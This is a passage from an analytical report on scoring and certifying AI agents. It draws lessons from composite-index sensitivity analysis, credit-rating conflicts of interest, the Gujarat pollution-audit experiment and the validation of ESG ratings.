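Each of these choices has several defensible options, so a ranking based on one set of choices can look more certain than it is. The OECD handbook recommends an uncertainty analysis. The analyst lists the choices, such as the weights, the aggregation rule and the missing-data rule, and the reasonable options for each. A computer then picks one option for each choice at random, recalculates every score and ranks the results. It repeats this thousands of times, and the analyst reports the range of ranks for each country or product instead of a single position.

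The handbook applies this to an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. On average, countries moved almost three places from their published rank. The aggregation rule had the largest effect of any single choice. With equal weights throughout, South Korea ranked 5th under an arithmetic mean, 9th under the method that compares countries in pairs and 16th under a geometric mean. The handbook concludes that the index isn't robust if experts really disagree this much about how to build it. When the analysts assumed that everyone had agreed on an arithmetic mean, the ranking became much more stable.

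Four invented agents are enough to show the method. They are scored from 0 to 100 on isolation, human approval, logging and outside testing, but the vendor of one agent, Cedar, has published nothing about logging.

| Agent | Isolation | Approval | Logging | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Birch | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Cedar | 80 | 70 | blank | 75 |
| Elm | 40 | 50 | 60 | 40 |

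We can use three sets of weights: equal weights, 40% for isolation with 20% for each of the others, and 40% for testing with 20% for each of the others. We can calculate the score as an arithmetic or a geometric mean, and count the blank as zero or leave it out. In the geometric mean, we replace a zero with 1, as the ProofAgent Index does. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, few enough to calculate them all rather than a random sample.

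| Agent | Lowest score | Highest score | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 37 | 74 | 1 | 4 |
| Birch | 65 | 65 | 1 | 3 |
| Cedar | 25 | 76 | 1 | 4 |
| Elm | 45 | 48 | 2 | 4 |

Three of the four agents come first under at least one of the 12 combinations. With equal weights, an arithmetic mean and zero for the blank, the order is Ash, Birch, Cedar, Elm. If the blank is left out instead, Cedar moves from third to first. A vendor could truthfully advertise Ash, Birch or Cedar as the top-ranked agent by choosing a suitable combination. Birch ranks above Elm in all 12 because it has a higher value on every indicator, but the order of every other pair changes.

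A sensitivity analysis then shows which choice is responsible. For each choice, the analyst works out an agent's average rank under each option and asks how much of the variation in its rank those averages explain:

$$S = \frac{\text{variance of the average ranks}}{\text{variance of all the ranks}}$$

Cedar's average rank is 3.33 when its missing logging answer counts as zero and 1 when that answer is left out. This choice alone explains 83% of the variation in Cedar's rank, so the rater should find out about Cedar's logging before spending time on the weights. For Ash, the weights explain 47% of the variation, and the aggregation rule and the missing-data rule explain 23% each. Ash has no missing answers, but the missing-data rule still affects its rank because Cedar overtakes Ash when Cedar's missing answer is left out.

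Requiring a score of at least 50 on every indicator would give a clearer result here. Ash and Elm would fail, Birch would pass, and Cedar could not be judged until its vendor explained its logging.

The range of ranks depends on which options the analyst includes. A rater could make a ranking look stable by comparing only formulas that are almost the same, and a vendor with a poor rank could make it look arbitrary by including absurd ones. The rater can guard against this by publishing the list of options, with a reason for each, before calculating any scores.

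WIPO, the UN agency behind the Global Innovation Index, reports that every rank in the 2025 edition lies within the 90% range from simulations of this kind (WIPO, 2025). The published ranks therefore aren't peculiar to one formula, but the ranges could still be wide, and the result doesn't show that the index measures innovation.

### Adding measurement error

Rank ranges like those for the four agents are calculated as if every value were exact. Values that come from tests contain sampling error, and the errors may be correlated across indicators, because an agent that happens to get easy test tasks may do better on several indicators at once.

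In *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026) simulated scores that combine accuracy, explainability and robustness. They calculated 95% intervals as if the errors in these measures were independent. Depending on the scenario, the intervals contained the true score between 80.2% and 99.8% of the time. The intervals were too narrow when the errors rose and fell together, and too wide when errors in one measure tended to offset errors in another.

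For an average of *p* indicators with equal weights and equally large errors, the correct interval is wider than the independent one by this factor, where *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors:

$$\sqrt{1 + (p-1)\rho}$$

With four indicators and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the margin of error grows by a factor of 1.38. A rater who treated the errors as independent and reported 65 ± 5 should have reported about 65 ± 7. The wider range extends below 60, which matters to an insurer with a cut-off there. If the score is the lowest of the four values, and that value is clearly below the others, the correlation makes almost no difference because only one indicator's error affects the score.

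### When the weights matter

Weights accounted for only 6% of the disagreement between ESG ratings, but they could matter more in scores for agents, partly because the effect of a weight depends on the number of indicators. With equal weights, each of the 64 ESG categories would make up about 1.6% of the total, so even doubling one weight could hardly change a company's rating. In a score with four indicators, each would make up 25%, so doubling one weight could have a much larger effect.

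The effect of changing the weights also depends on how much an agent's indicator scores differ. If a rater moves 10 percentage points of weight from one indicator to another, the total changes by a tenth of the difference between the two scores. For an agent with 70 on one and 60 on the other, that is 1 point. The refund agent has full marks for its sandbox and none for outside testing, so moving that much weight from the sandbox to outside testing would reduce its total from 60 to 50. Yes-or-no checklists often produce differences this large.

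The 6% is also small partly because differences in measurement and scope made the total disagreement very large. If raters of agents agree on definitions and work from the same evidence, those differences will shrink, and weights will account for a larger share of the remaining disagreement.

The planned changes to RiskRubric, as Catteddu lists them, show both effects. The total for an unchanged product with 40 for security and 80 for everything else would rise from 70 to 72 because security would count for less. The total for a product with 80 under every old heading and 20 under the new one, excessive agency, would fall from 80 to about 70. In these examples, the choice of what to include matters more than the new weights, as it did for ESG ratings.

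But weights can also matter a great deal. In the OECD handbook's technology index, which has only eight indicators, Norway ranked between 5th and 16th under five weighting methods. Even without the method that gives each country the weights that suit it best, Norway ranked between 9th and 16th.

Weights matter most when indicators are negatively correlated. Lagüera González and colleagues found that one indicator in the Global Innovation Index, which measures how young a country's population is, had a correlation of −0.76 with the overall index. They warn that strong negative correlations make a ranking more sensitive to the choice of weights. Almost any weights will put agents in the same order if those that do well on one indicator also do well on the rest, but the order depends on the weights if they do badly on the rest.

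Agent scores that combine capability with protection are likely to depend heavily on the weights. Neelou and colleagues report that the most powerful agents tend to have the least protection, so the weights in an average of the two would largely determine whether powerful or well-protected agents ranked highest.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that none of the 22 weights in their benchmark comes from data. They use equal weights by default, publish a separate score for each dimension, and advise evaluators to compare the rankings under at least three sets of weights and flag any reversals. Equal weights are still a choice, and they can favor one topic over another. If a checklist has three questions about logging and one about isolation, equal weights give logging three times the influence.

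## Finding out who gains from a high score

A vendor could put Ash, Birch or Cedar first by choosing among 12 defensible formulas. A rater has the same choice, and what it picks depends partly on who pays for the score and whether the payer can switch to another rater. The best evidence comes from credit ratings, where researchers have compared ratings before and after agencies changed who pays them, and before and after a new competitor entered the market.

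### How issuers came to pay for bond ratings

Until the early 1970s, the main credit rating agencies charged investors for ratings. They then switched to the issuer-pays model, in which the issuer, the company selling bonds to borrow money, pays for its own rating and everyone else sees it for free. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the observation that the switch came as cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to pass ratings on without paying. In 2008, S&P charged corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed for most transactions, with a minimum of $67,500. At the top rate, a $500 million bond would bring in $212,500. A better rating lowers the interest the issuer has to pay, so the agency's customer wants a high rating more than an accurate one.

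Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings four years before S&P, which started in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. This rise is measured against Moody's ratings, so a general improvement in bonds can't explain it.

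The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, which cut the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Jiang and colleagues found the increase only in bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where the agency or the issuer had more to gain.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors. One possible reason is that, according to Becker and Milbourn, agencies consider a company's private information only if the company pays them. S&P may therefore have raised some ratings because issuers had shared good news with it. The link with fees makes it more likely that S&P raised ratings to earn fees, but it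 isn't conclusive, because borrowers with weak credit also have the most to gain from sharing good news.

### Shopping for the best rating

An issuer that can choose its rater can ask several and use the highest rating. This practice, called rating shopping, inflates scores even if every rater is honest. Suppose the refund agent deserves a 60, and three raters each have an equal chance of giving it 50, 60 or 70. Their ratings will average 60, but if the vendor asks all three and publishes only the highest, the published score will average about 67 and have a 70% chance of being 70. The more the raters disagree, the more the vendor gains by shopping.

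Shopping for a better rating is difficult with US corporate bonds because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all the taxable ones sold to the public, whether or not the issuer pays. They can do this because the issuers publish extensive financial data. An issuer that dislikes its ratings can add one from Fitch, the third large agency, but it can't remove the other two.

Issuers had far more control over ratings of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans or bonds and divides the income into layers called tranches. The safest tranche gets paid first and usually carries the top rating, AAA. Outsiders couldn't rate a CDO from public data, so an issuer could avoid an unwelcome rating by withholding information. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, add that the banks designing CDOs had free access to the agencies' rating software. The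 banks often knew the probable rating before requesting one, and could redesign the CDO to change it. If a bank and an agency still disagreed, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

### When raters loosen their standards

A rater can also lower its standards to avoid losing a client. In August 2004, Moody's introduced a model that let banks sell more top-rated mortgage securities. A week later, S&P moved to revise its methods, and one of its executives urged colleagues to adjust the requirements for securities backed by commercial property because of the "threat of losing deals", according to the Arizona Daily Star.

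*Rating Shopping or Catering?* compares this explanation with shopping, in which issuers simply pick the more generous agency. CDO tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated AAA by only one. If shopping were the whole explanation, the tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer. Agencies also raised ratings beyond what their own models supported when their competitor made more lenient assumptions. The second rating was therefore poor confirmation of the first. Both practices may have occurred, since Griffin and Tang cite other research that found signs of shopping in the same market.

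Griffin and Tang measured how far one large rating agency departed from its own model. They collected 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and compared the share of each that the model would have rated AAA with the share the agency did rate AAA. The correlation between the two shares was only 0.49. The agency had adjusted the AAA share upwards in 84% of cases, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points.

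The CDOs that did worst in the model received the largest upward adjustments. In the lowest fifth, the model supported a AAA rating for 42.6% of the CDO, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. In the highest fifth, the adjustment was close to zero. Factors that could justify overruling the model, such as an experienced manager or an insurance policy, didn't explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades later, which is what we would expect if the analysts were wrong to overrule the model. The study can't show why the analysts made the changes, and Griffin and Tang point out that evidence of deliberate mishandling was mostly limited to a few embarrassing emails.

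The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry into the crisis, used Moody's as its case study. In 2006, Moody's gave its top rating to $869 billion of mortgage securities, and 83% of them were later downgraded (Angelides, 2010, *Opening Remarks of Chairman Phil Angelides*). House prices had fallen only about 4% from their peak when the mass downgrades began, so the size of the crash doesn't fully explain why the ratings failed. But the 83% figure doesn't isolate the effect of having issuers pay for their ratings. The commission blamed pressure from those firms and the pursuit of market share, along with flawed computer models, a lack of resources and weak public oversight.

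### What a new competitor did to ratings

Regulators had long hoped that more competition would improve credit ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this by studying Fitch's growth in the corporate bond market. Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. This let them compare how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed in industries where Fitch was strong with how they changed where it was weak.

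Where Fitch had a larger share, the older agencies' ratings were higher and less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. The ratings were also worse at separating safe companies from risky ones. In one analysis of S&P's ratings, companies in the lower, "speculative" grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those in the higher, "investment" grades when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

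Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries whose defaults were hard to predict. They found that companies' accounts did not also predict defaults less well where Fitch was strong. In another test, they predicted Fitch's growth from its 1995 market shares, which can't reflect later events. Their preferred explanation is that an agency protects its reputation because it expects to earn money from it for years, and a new competitor reduces those future earnings.

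More competition doesn't always have this effect. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance companies' ratings in which S&P's entry as a second rater improved the information. For agents, we should therefore ask how raters compete, since a new rater can win business by being more accurate if buyers choose the rater, or by being more generous if vendors do.

### How far reputation restrains raters

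An agency that gives undeserved ratings may eventually be unable to sell them. Becker and Milbourn cite Covitz and Harrison (2003), who found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002. A theoretical paper, *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, also concludes that reputation can keep ratings sound. It puts more of the blame on regulators who used ratings to set bank capital requirements. A similar problem could arise if a purchasing rule or an insurance policy required a minimum agent score, because vendors would then value the score even if nobody believed it.

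The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank that defends issuer-pays, argues that even during the crisis, lower-rated mortgage securities and CDOs defaulted more often than higher-rated ones. This supports the ranking, but ratings can put securities in the right order and still be far too high, and many investors bought AAA securities because they expected almost no losses.

Ratings of corporate bonds appear to have been inflated less than ratings of structured products such as CDOs. S&P's switch to issuer-pays raised corporate ratings by a fifth of a category. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its own model and default standards, the CDO tranches it rated AAA would have been rated BBB on average, three letter grades lower. The two studies use different methods, so the comparison is rough, and Becker and Milbourn's results show that corporate ratings were inflated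 too. But the corporate market had better safeguards, since outsiders could check the rated companies' accounts and issuers couldn't suppress a bad rating.

Agents are closer to CDOs in this respect, because the buyer can't see the system's instructions or logs, the product is new, and the vendor controls most of the evidence. Reputation should work best for common harms, such as wrongful refunds, because customers will discover within months that a score was too generous. It will work less well for a rare, very expensive failure, which may not happen until the rater has collected years of fees.

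### Conflicts of interest when investors pay

Investors usually pay for ESG ratings, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest but not every reason to rate generously. An investor who already owns a company's shares may not want its rating downgraded. *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, from Competition Policy International, quotes a complaint about credit ratings that "issuers want high ratings; investors don't want rating downgrades".

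CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises preliminary evidence that participants' ratings were biased by the positions of their investor clients. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were presumably more likely to notice it. These were credit ratings, but an ESG rater with investor clients faces the same pressure.

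An ESG rater may have other business with the companies it scores. S&P Global, for example, also sells credit ratings, so a company that dislikes its ESG score may be paying S&P for a credit rating. If a large fund owns shares in both the rater and the rated company, a generous score could benefit the fund twice. A rater should disclose ties like these even if investors pay for every rating. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) similarly argues that ending issuer-pays would not by itself make credit ratings accurate.

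### When paperwork earns more than testing

A vendor can also game its score without the rater's help. Gaming a score means raising it without improving what it is supposed to measure, and it doesn't require lying. A vendor has limited working hours and will tend to spend them on whatever raises the score most per hour. Economists call this a multitasking problem.

Suppose the team behind the refund agent has 60 hours before its next rating, and the agent makes 8 wrongful refunds per 1,000 requests. Writing a technical description of one control takes 5 hours and doesn't change the agent. One round of attack tests, including repairs, takes 20 hours and prevents one wrongful refund per 1,000 requests. At first, the rater gives 5 points for either. Later, it gives 1 point for a description and 10 for a round of tests.

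| How the team spends 60 hours | Points under the old rule | Points under the new rule | Wrongful refunds per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes 12 controls | 60 | 12 | 8 |
| Runs 3 rounds of tests and repairs | 15 | 30 | 5 |

Under the old rule, an hour of writing descriptions earns 1 point and an hour of testing earns 0.25, so a team that wants a high score will write descriptions, which may all be accurate. The new rule gives 0.2 points for an hour of writing and 0.5 for an hour of testing, so the same team will test instead, which leads to fewer wrongful refunds. The rater has to consider how long each task takes as well as how important it is. If descriptions had stayed at 5 points, a round of tests would have needed more than 20 points to earn more per hour than writing.

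AIRQ's evidence caps create a milder version of this problem, because a vendor can raise a control's score from 1 point to 2 by documenting it, without changing the product. The extra point is still reasonable because the evidence is better.

A rater could require the descriptions for entry but give no points for them. Buyers would still get the documents, and vendors would gain nothing by writing more than necessary. A vendor could also earn the testing points by running three rounds of very easy tests, so someone else should choose and run the attacks. If the vendor hires that person, though, they have the same conflict of interest as a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rates.

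### The Gujarat audit experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in India, had this problem with pollution audits. Since 1996, it has required plants with high pollution potential to submit one every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured emissions in three seasons and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. But plants reported paying about 24,000 for an audit, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

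Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment to change the auditors' incentives. They divided the plants at random, with 233 under a new system and 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it couldn't choose a lenient one.
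- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced and measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

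The researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, to see how honest its audits were. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had reported readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, for 73% of plants, while only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

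The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the whole improvement. Some false reporting remained, though. For airborne particles, auditors under the new system placed 39% of plants just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

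About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions themselves and found that plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. An honest report put them at the greatest risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had disconnected the electricity or water of about one plant in ten.

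Because the plants received all four changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Back-checks give an auditor little reason to be honest if a reputation for leniency still brings in clients, and assigning auditors at random does little good if the fee doesn't cover the work. They also have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year.

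### What would carry over to software

Back-checks should be easier for agents than for chimneys, because a second tester can repeat hundreds of attacks on the refund agent without a site visit. But the vendor can replace the model or tighten a setting between the two tests, so the scheme needs a way to confirm that both testers had the same version. An agent may also respond differently to the same request, so the rater should compare rates over many attempts before concluding that the first tester was dishonest.

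In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, which gave plants a chance to run their filters on the day. A vendor could similarly give a known tester's account stricter settings than its customers get. Back-checkers should use an ordinary customer account where possible, and shouldn't announce when they will test.

Random assignment requires several testers who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year and 34 in the second, all measuring the same pollutants with standard procedures. Agent testing has no equivalent to a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. If one tester counts an attempted refund as a failure and another counts only completed ones, their results will differ because of their definitions, and a back-check can't show whether either tester was honest.

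The effect on pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce. Plants cleaned up because a regulator could shut them down, whereas most agent ratings are voluntary, and a vendor that expects a bad result can withdraw. Even in Gujarat, where the audit was compulsory, roughly 30% of the plants in the study submitted no report in a given year. A strict rating scheme for agents would need large buyers or insurers to insist that vendors take part. Those buyers or insurers could also fund the central pool, or the scheme could charge every vendor the same fee before assigning a tester.

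### Who pays for AIUC-1 certificates

AIUC-1, the agent standard from Rune Kvist's start-up AIUC, has more than 50 controls, an annual audit and quarterly technical retests. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares its incentives to those of issuer-pays credit ratings, where the company being rated pays the rating agency. The vendor seeking certification chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible.

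The auditor has some independence. According to a listing on AWS Marketplace (2026), an AIUC-1 auditor can't also help a client prepare, and Schellman, the first accredited auditor, describes itself as an assessor only. But by Schellman's account, AIUC helps the client fix any gaps and then tests whether the agent is ready. The separation between adviser and assessor therefore doesn't apply to AIUC, which has a reason to find that its own advice worked.

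AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on bad certificates, because losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC. Kvist also told Fortune that insurance can align incentives where voluntary commitments and top-down regulation struggle. Bearing those losses would make AIUC different from credit rating agencies, which didn't have to compensate investors for each bad rating. The strength of the incentive depends on who pays the claims. According to *AIUC-1 Explained*, by the security vendor Mindgard, AIUC's income may include commissions that rise when the insurer has fewer losses. AIUC would lose less money from a missed commission than from paying a claim. A buyer should ask what share of each loss AIUC would bear, and whether vendors can get a certificate without buying the insurance, which would leave AIUC with less at stake.

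Vendor payment also has an advantage here, as it may have had for S&P. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, says AIUC-1 requires auditors to review production code, configuration and logs, and agents to be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. A rater working from public documents never sees most of this. Sensiba earns fees from these audits, so its praise for the standard calls for caution, but the access is valuable.

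According to the AWS listing, AIUC-1 had only one accredited auditor in February 2026. More auditors will make random assignment possible, but they will also let vendors look for a lenient one. AIUC could prevent this by assigning the auditors itself, though someone independent would still have to recheck AIUC's own tests.

### What else the rater sells

AIRQ has a different conflict of interest. Adversa AI promotes it as the first independent rating of agent security, and because it uses public documents, it doesn't need a vendor's permission to publish a low score, just as issuers in the corporate bond market couldn't suppress a rating. But Adversa AI also sells agent security, so it may benefit from low scores, which make its products seem more necessary, or from indicators that match what it offers. It may also want to please a rated vendor that could become a customer. Because these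 motives conflict, we can't predict whether the scores are too high or too low. Adversa AI could reduce the doubt by marking which rated vendors are its customers and letting an outsider rescore a random sample of them.

One rater's conflict of interest can also affect another rater's score. In its scoring method, Adversa AI lists an AIUC-1 certificate among the features of an agent with top marks for monitoring, but it also says that certificates don't directly add points. If a certificate does help, a lenient AIUC-1 audit could raise an agent's AIRQ score even when the vendor has never paid Adversa AI.

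### Who chooses the tested configuration

AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, and with which tools and data, as Zeltser explains. The refund agent's vendor could submit a version that can read orders but not pay refunds, then advertise the certificate on the page for the full product. The certificate would be accurate but nearly useless to the online shop. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

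AIRQ limits this by scoring the documented default configuration. A vendor could still ship strict defaults that it expects most customers to relax. A buyer should compare the tested settings with the ones it will use, and ask for a new test if any difference affects what the agent can do.

### Whether poor results can stay private

A certificate records a pass, so unless the certifier also publishes failures, a buyer who finds no certificate can't tell whether the vendor failed, withdrew or never applied. Even a certified agent may have done badly since its audit. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly retest, because the AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit.

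AIRQ's evidence rules also reward selective publication, because published tests can raise the maximum points for a control, while published attacks count against the agent. A vendor with weak defences therefore gains by discouraging researchers, and any vendor gains by commissioning private tests and publishing only the favourable results.

Contracts can prevent this if the parties settle the terms before anyone knows the result. The vendor and tester should register each test with the rater before it starts, naming the agent's version and configuration, and the tester should send the result directly to the rater. If the vendor cancels a test, it should stay on the register with the reason for the cancellation. If the refund agent's vendor commissions three tests and gets scores of 50, 60 and 70, it can still advertise the 70, but the rater and the buyer will see all three.

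## How other ratings fared when compared with outcomes

Even if the refund agent's vendor publishes all three of its test scores, a buyer won't know whether agents that score 70 pay fewer wrongful refunds than agents that score 50. Finding out requires comparing the scores with what happened afterwards. Credit rating agencies have done this for decades, and researchers have done it for some ESG and security ratings. The results vary a lot, depending partly on what kind of evidence went into the rating.

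### The accuracy ratio

The usual test of a credit rating is whether the companies that defaulted had lower ratings than the ones that didn't. Suppose an agency rates ten companies, and two default within a year. Pairing each defaulter with each of the eight survivors gives 16 pairs. A pair is in the right order if the defaulter had the lower rating.

Suppose the defaulters had the lowest and the fourth-lowest ratings. The first is in the right order with all eight survivors. The second is in the right order with six, but two survivors had even lower ratings. That makes 14 pairs in the right order and 2 in the wrong order. The accuracy ratio is the difference between these two numbers, divided by the number of pairs:

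$$\text{accuracy ratio} = \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all pairs}} = \frac{14 - 2}{16} = 0.75$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, random ratings score about 0, and an exactly reversed ranking scores −1. If a defaulter and a survivor have the same rating, the pair counts as neither right nor wrong. With only two defaults, the ratio is sensitive to small changes, and one more pair in the wrong order would lower it to 0.625.

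### Credit ratings and defaults

S&P calls its version of this measure the Gini ratio and reports it as a percentage. S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) gives a one-year Gini ratio of 89.4% for 2024, which means about 95% of pairs were in the right order if ties count as half. The weighted average since 1981 is 82.9%.

The 2024 figure is high mainly because most of the companies that defaulted were already in visible trouble. Of the 130 defaulters that had a rating at the start of the year, 97 were in the lowest category, CCC or below, which held only about 5% of rated companies. Failures are harder to predict further ahead, and the long-run average falls to 75.1% over three years and 69.2% over seven. A buyer who signs a three-year contract for an agent therefore shouldn't rely on a score tested only over one year.

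The ratio also depends on which companies are in the sample. In 2024 it was 86.2% for US companies, while S&P Global reports 76.8% for emerging markets. Mixing different kinds of companies can raise it. The long-run one-year average is about 80% for financial companies and 81% for nonfinancial companies, but 83% for both together, because some of the added pairs are easy to rank. A rater of AI agents could raise its ratio in a similar way by mixing simple chat products with agents that control a whole computer.

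A good ranking doesn't tell anyone how many companies will default. The study's yearly default rates show how far apart the two can be:

| Year | BB | B | CCC or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.20% | 0.25% | 15.24% |
| 2009 | 0.76% | 10.87% | 49.46% |
| 2021 | 0.00% | 0.52% | 10.96% |
| 2024 | 0.17% | 1.72% | 28.36% |

In every year from 1983 to 2024, companies rated BB defaulted less often than those rated B, which defaulted less often than those rated CCC or lower. But the default rate for B was 43 times as high in 2009 as in 2007, and in 1991 it reached 13.84%, higher than the 2021 rate for companies rated CCC or lower. The risk of default at each rating changed with the economy. New attack methods could likewise change the risk at each agent score, even if the scores still ranked agents correctly, and an insurer that had set its premiums from a quiet year would lose a lot of money.

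An obvious weakness of S&P's figures is that the agency is evaluating its own ratings and helps define the outcome. Nearly 60% of the defaults in 2024 were distressed exchanges, in which a struggling borrower gets its lenders to accept materially less than it originally promised, and S&P decides which deals count. A smaller agency, KBRA, found a similar pattern, though. Its *Global Cumulative Default Rate Study* (2026) reports that its lower, "non-investment-grade" ratings had a ten-year default rate nearly 18 times that of its investment-grade ones. S&P's study covers companies, so its good results don't extend to the mortgage securities and CDOs whose ratings failed in the financial crisis.

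### Recorded problems and recorded strengths

ESG ratings have no equivalent of default, but environmental regulators keep records of pollution, fines and spills. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007 working paper; journal article 2009) used these records to test the ratings of KLD, then the agency whose ratings academics used most. The sample was 588 large US companies from 1991 to 2003.

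KLD gave each company a yes or no on seven environmental "concerns", such as hazardous waste and regulatory problems, and seven "strengths", such as recycling and pollution prevention. The split is useful here because several of the concerns recorded problems that had already occurred, while some of the strengths recorded programmes meant to improve environmental performance.

The researchers compared companies of similar size in the same industry and year. Companies with more concerns did worse, but the study found no large or statistically significant difference for companies with more strengths. The table shows how outcomes differed with one extra concern, before and after adjusting for the company's earlier record on the same outcome.

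| Outcome | Average | With one more concern | Allowing for past record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | n/a | Nearly three times as high | 33% higher |
| Value of penalties | $2,040 | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Penalties per year | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Chance of a major spill | 14.0% | 16.6% | 16.1% |

The penalties and spills came two years after the rating. The emissions row is a weaker test of forecasting because the emissions were from the same year as the rating, although the regulator didn't publish the figures until about two years later.

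The last column matters most because bad polluters tend to stay bad polluters, so a rater could predict a company's emissions fairly well from the previous year's. Most of the apparent effect of a concern on emissions disappears once the model includes past emissions. The remaining effect is evidence that KLD's analysts knew a little extra about these companies. A model with industry, size, year and past emissions explained 83.1% of the variation in emissions, and adding all 14 KLD items raised this to 83.2%. With the KLD items but without past emissions, the model explained only 74.5%.

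Chatterji and colleagues conclude that KLD wasn't making the best use of public data. One reason is that it reduced detailed records to yes-or-no ratings, which treated a company slightly over the threshold the same as one far beyond it. KLD also flagged only 53% of the 32 companies with the highest emissions relative to sales as having substantial emissions. It flagged 81% of the 31 largest polluters in absolute terms, which suggests that a company's size affected whether KLD noticed its pollution.

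Academics usually subtracted the concerns from the strengths to get a single score, but including the strengths weakened the link with emissions. One extra concern went with nearly three times the emissions, while a one-point drop in the net score went with only about twice. Companies with more strengths also tended to have more concerns, so subtraction could give a company with five of each the same score as a company with none. A governance score that adds points for a sandbox and subtracts them for a known breach has the same problem.

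The study may underestimate how well the strength ratings work. It measures only harms, so it would miss the benefits of a cleaner product that earned a company a strength. It also covers only US facilities, and a company could have moved its dirtiest work abroad. But these limitations don't explain the result for pollution prevention, which should reduce pollution. Companies with that strength had somewhat lower emissions and penalties, but the differences could have been due to chance.

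### Promises and results

KLD's strengths included both policies and real achievements. A more recent project separates the two for many more companies, and its conclusion has changed over time.

In *Tilting the wrong firms?*, Bams and van der Kroft (2022) sorted 169 items of ESG data on 7,232 companies into promises (reports, policies, activities and targets) and results (measured outcomes, such as emissions, and public controversies). ESG ratings from three agencies rose with the promises and often fell as the results improved. The promises didn't come true, even up to 15 years later. A portfolio of the top-rated 10% of companies in each industry had 40% more emissions than the market as a whole. The paper called this rating inflation.

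The version of *Tilting the wrong firms?* (Bams and van der Kroft, 2026) published in February is much more favorable to the ratings. It covers 9,130 companies in 77 countries up to 2022, and it calls the promises "aspirations". The ratings still follow what companies say they'll do. When a company's aspiration score was one standard deviation higher, its rating was 0.19 to 0.55 standard deviations higher, depending on the agency. Better results made no difference to the ratings from MSCI and FTSE, and were associated with very slightly lower ratings from S&P and Sustainalytics. Companies with policies and targets on carbon emissions scored up to 0.76 points higher out of 10, while their actual emissions had almost no effect.

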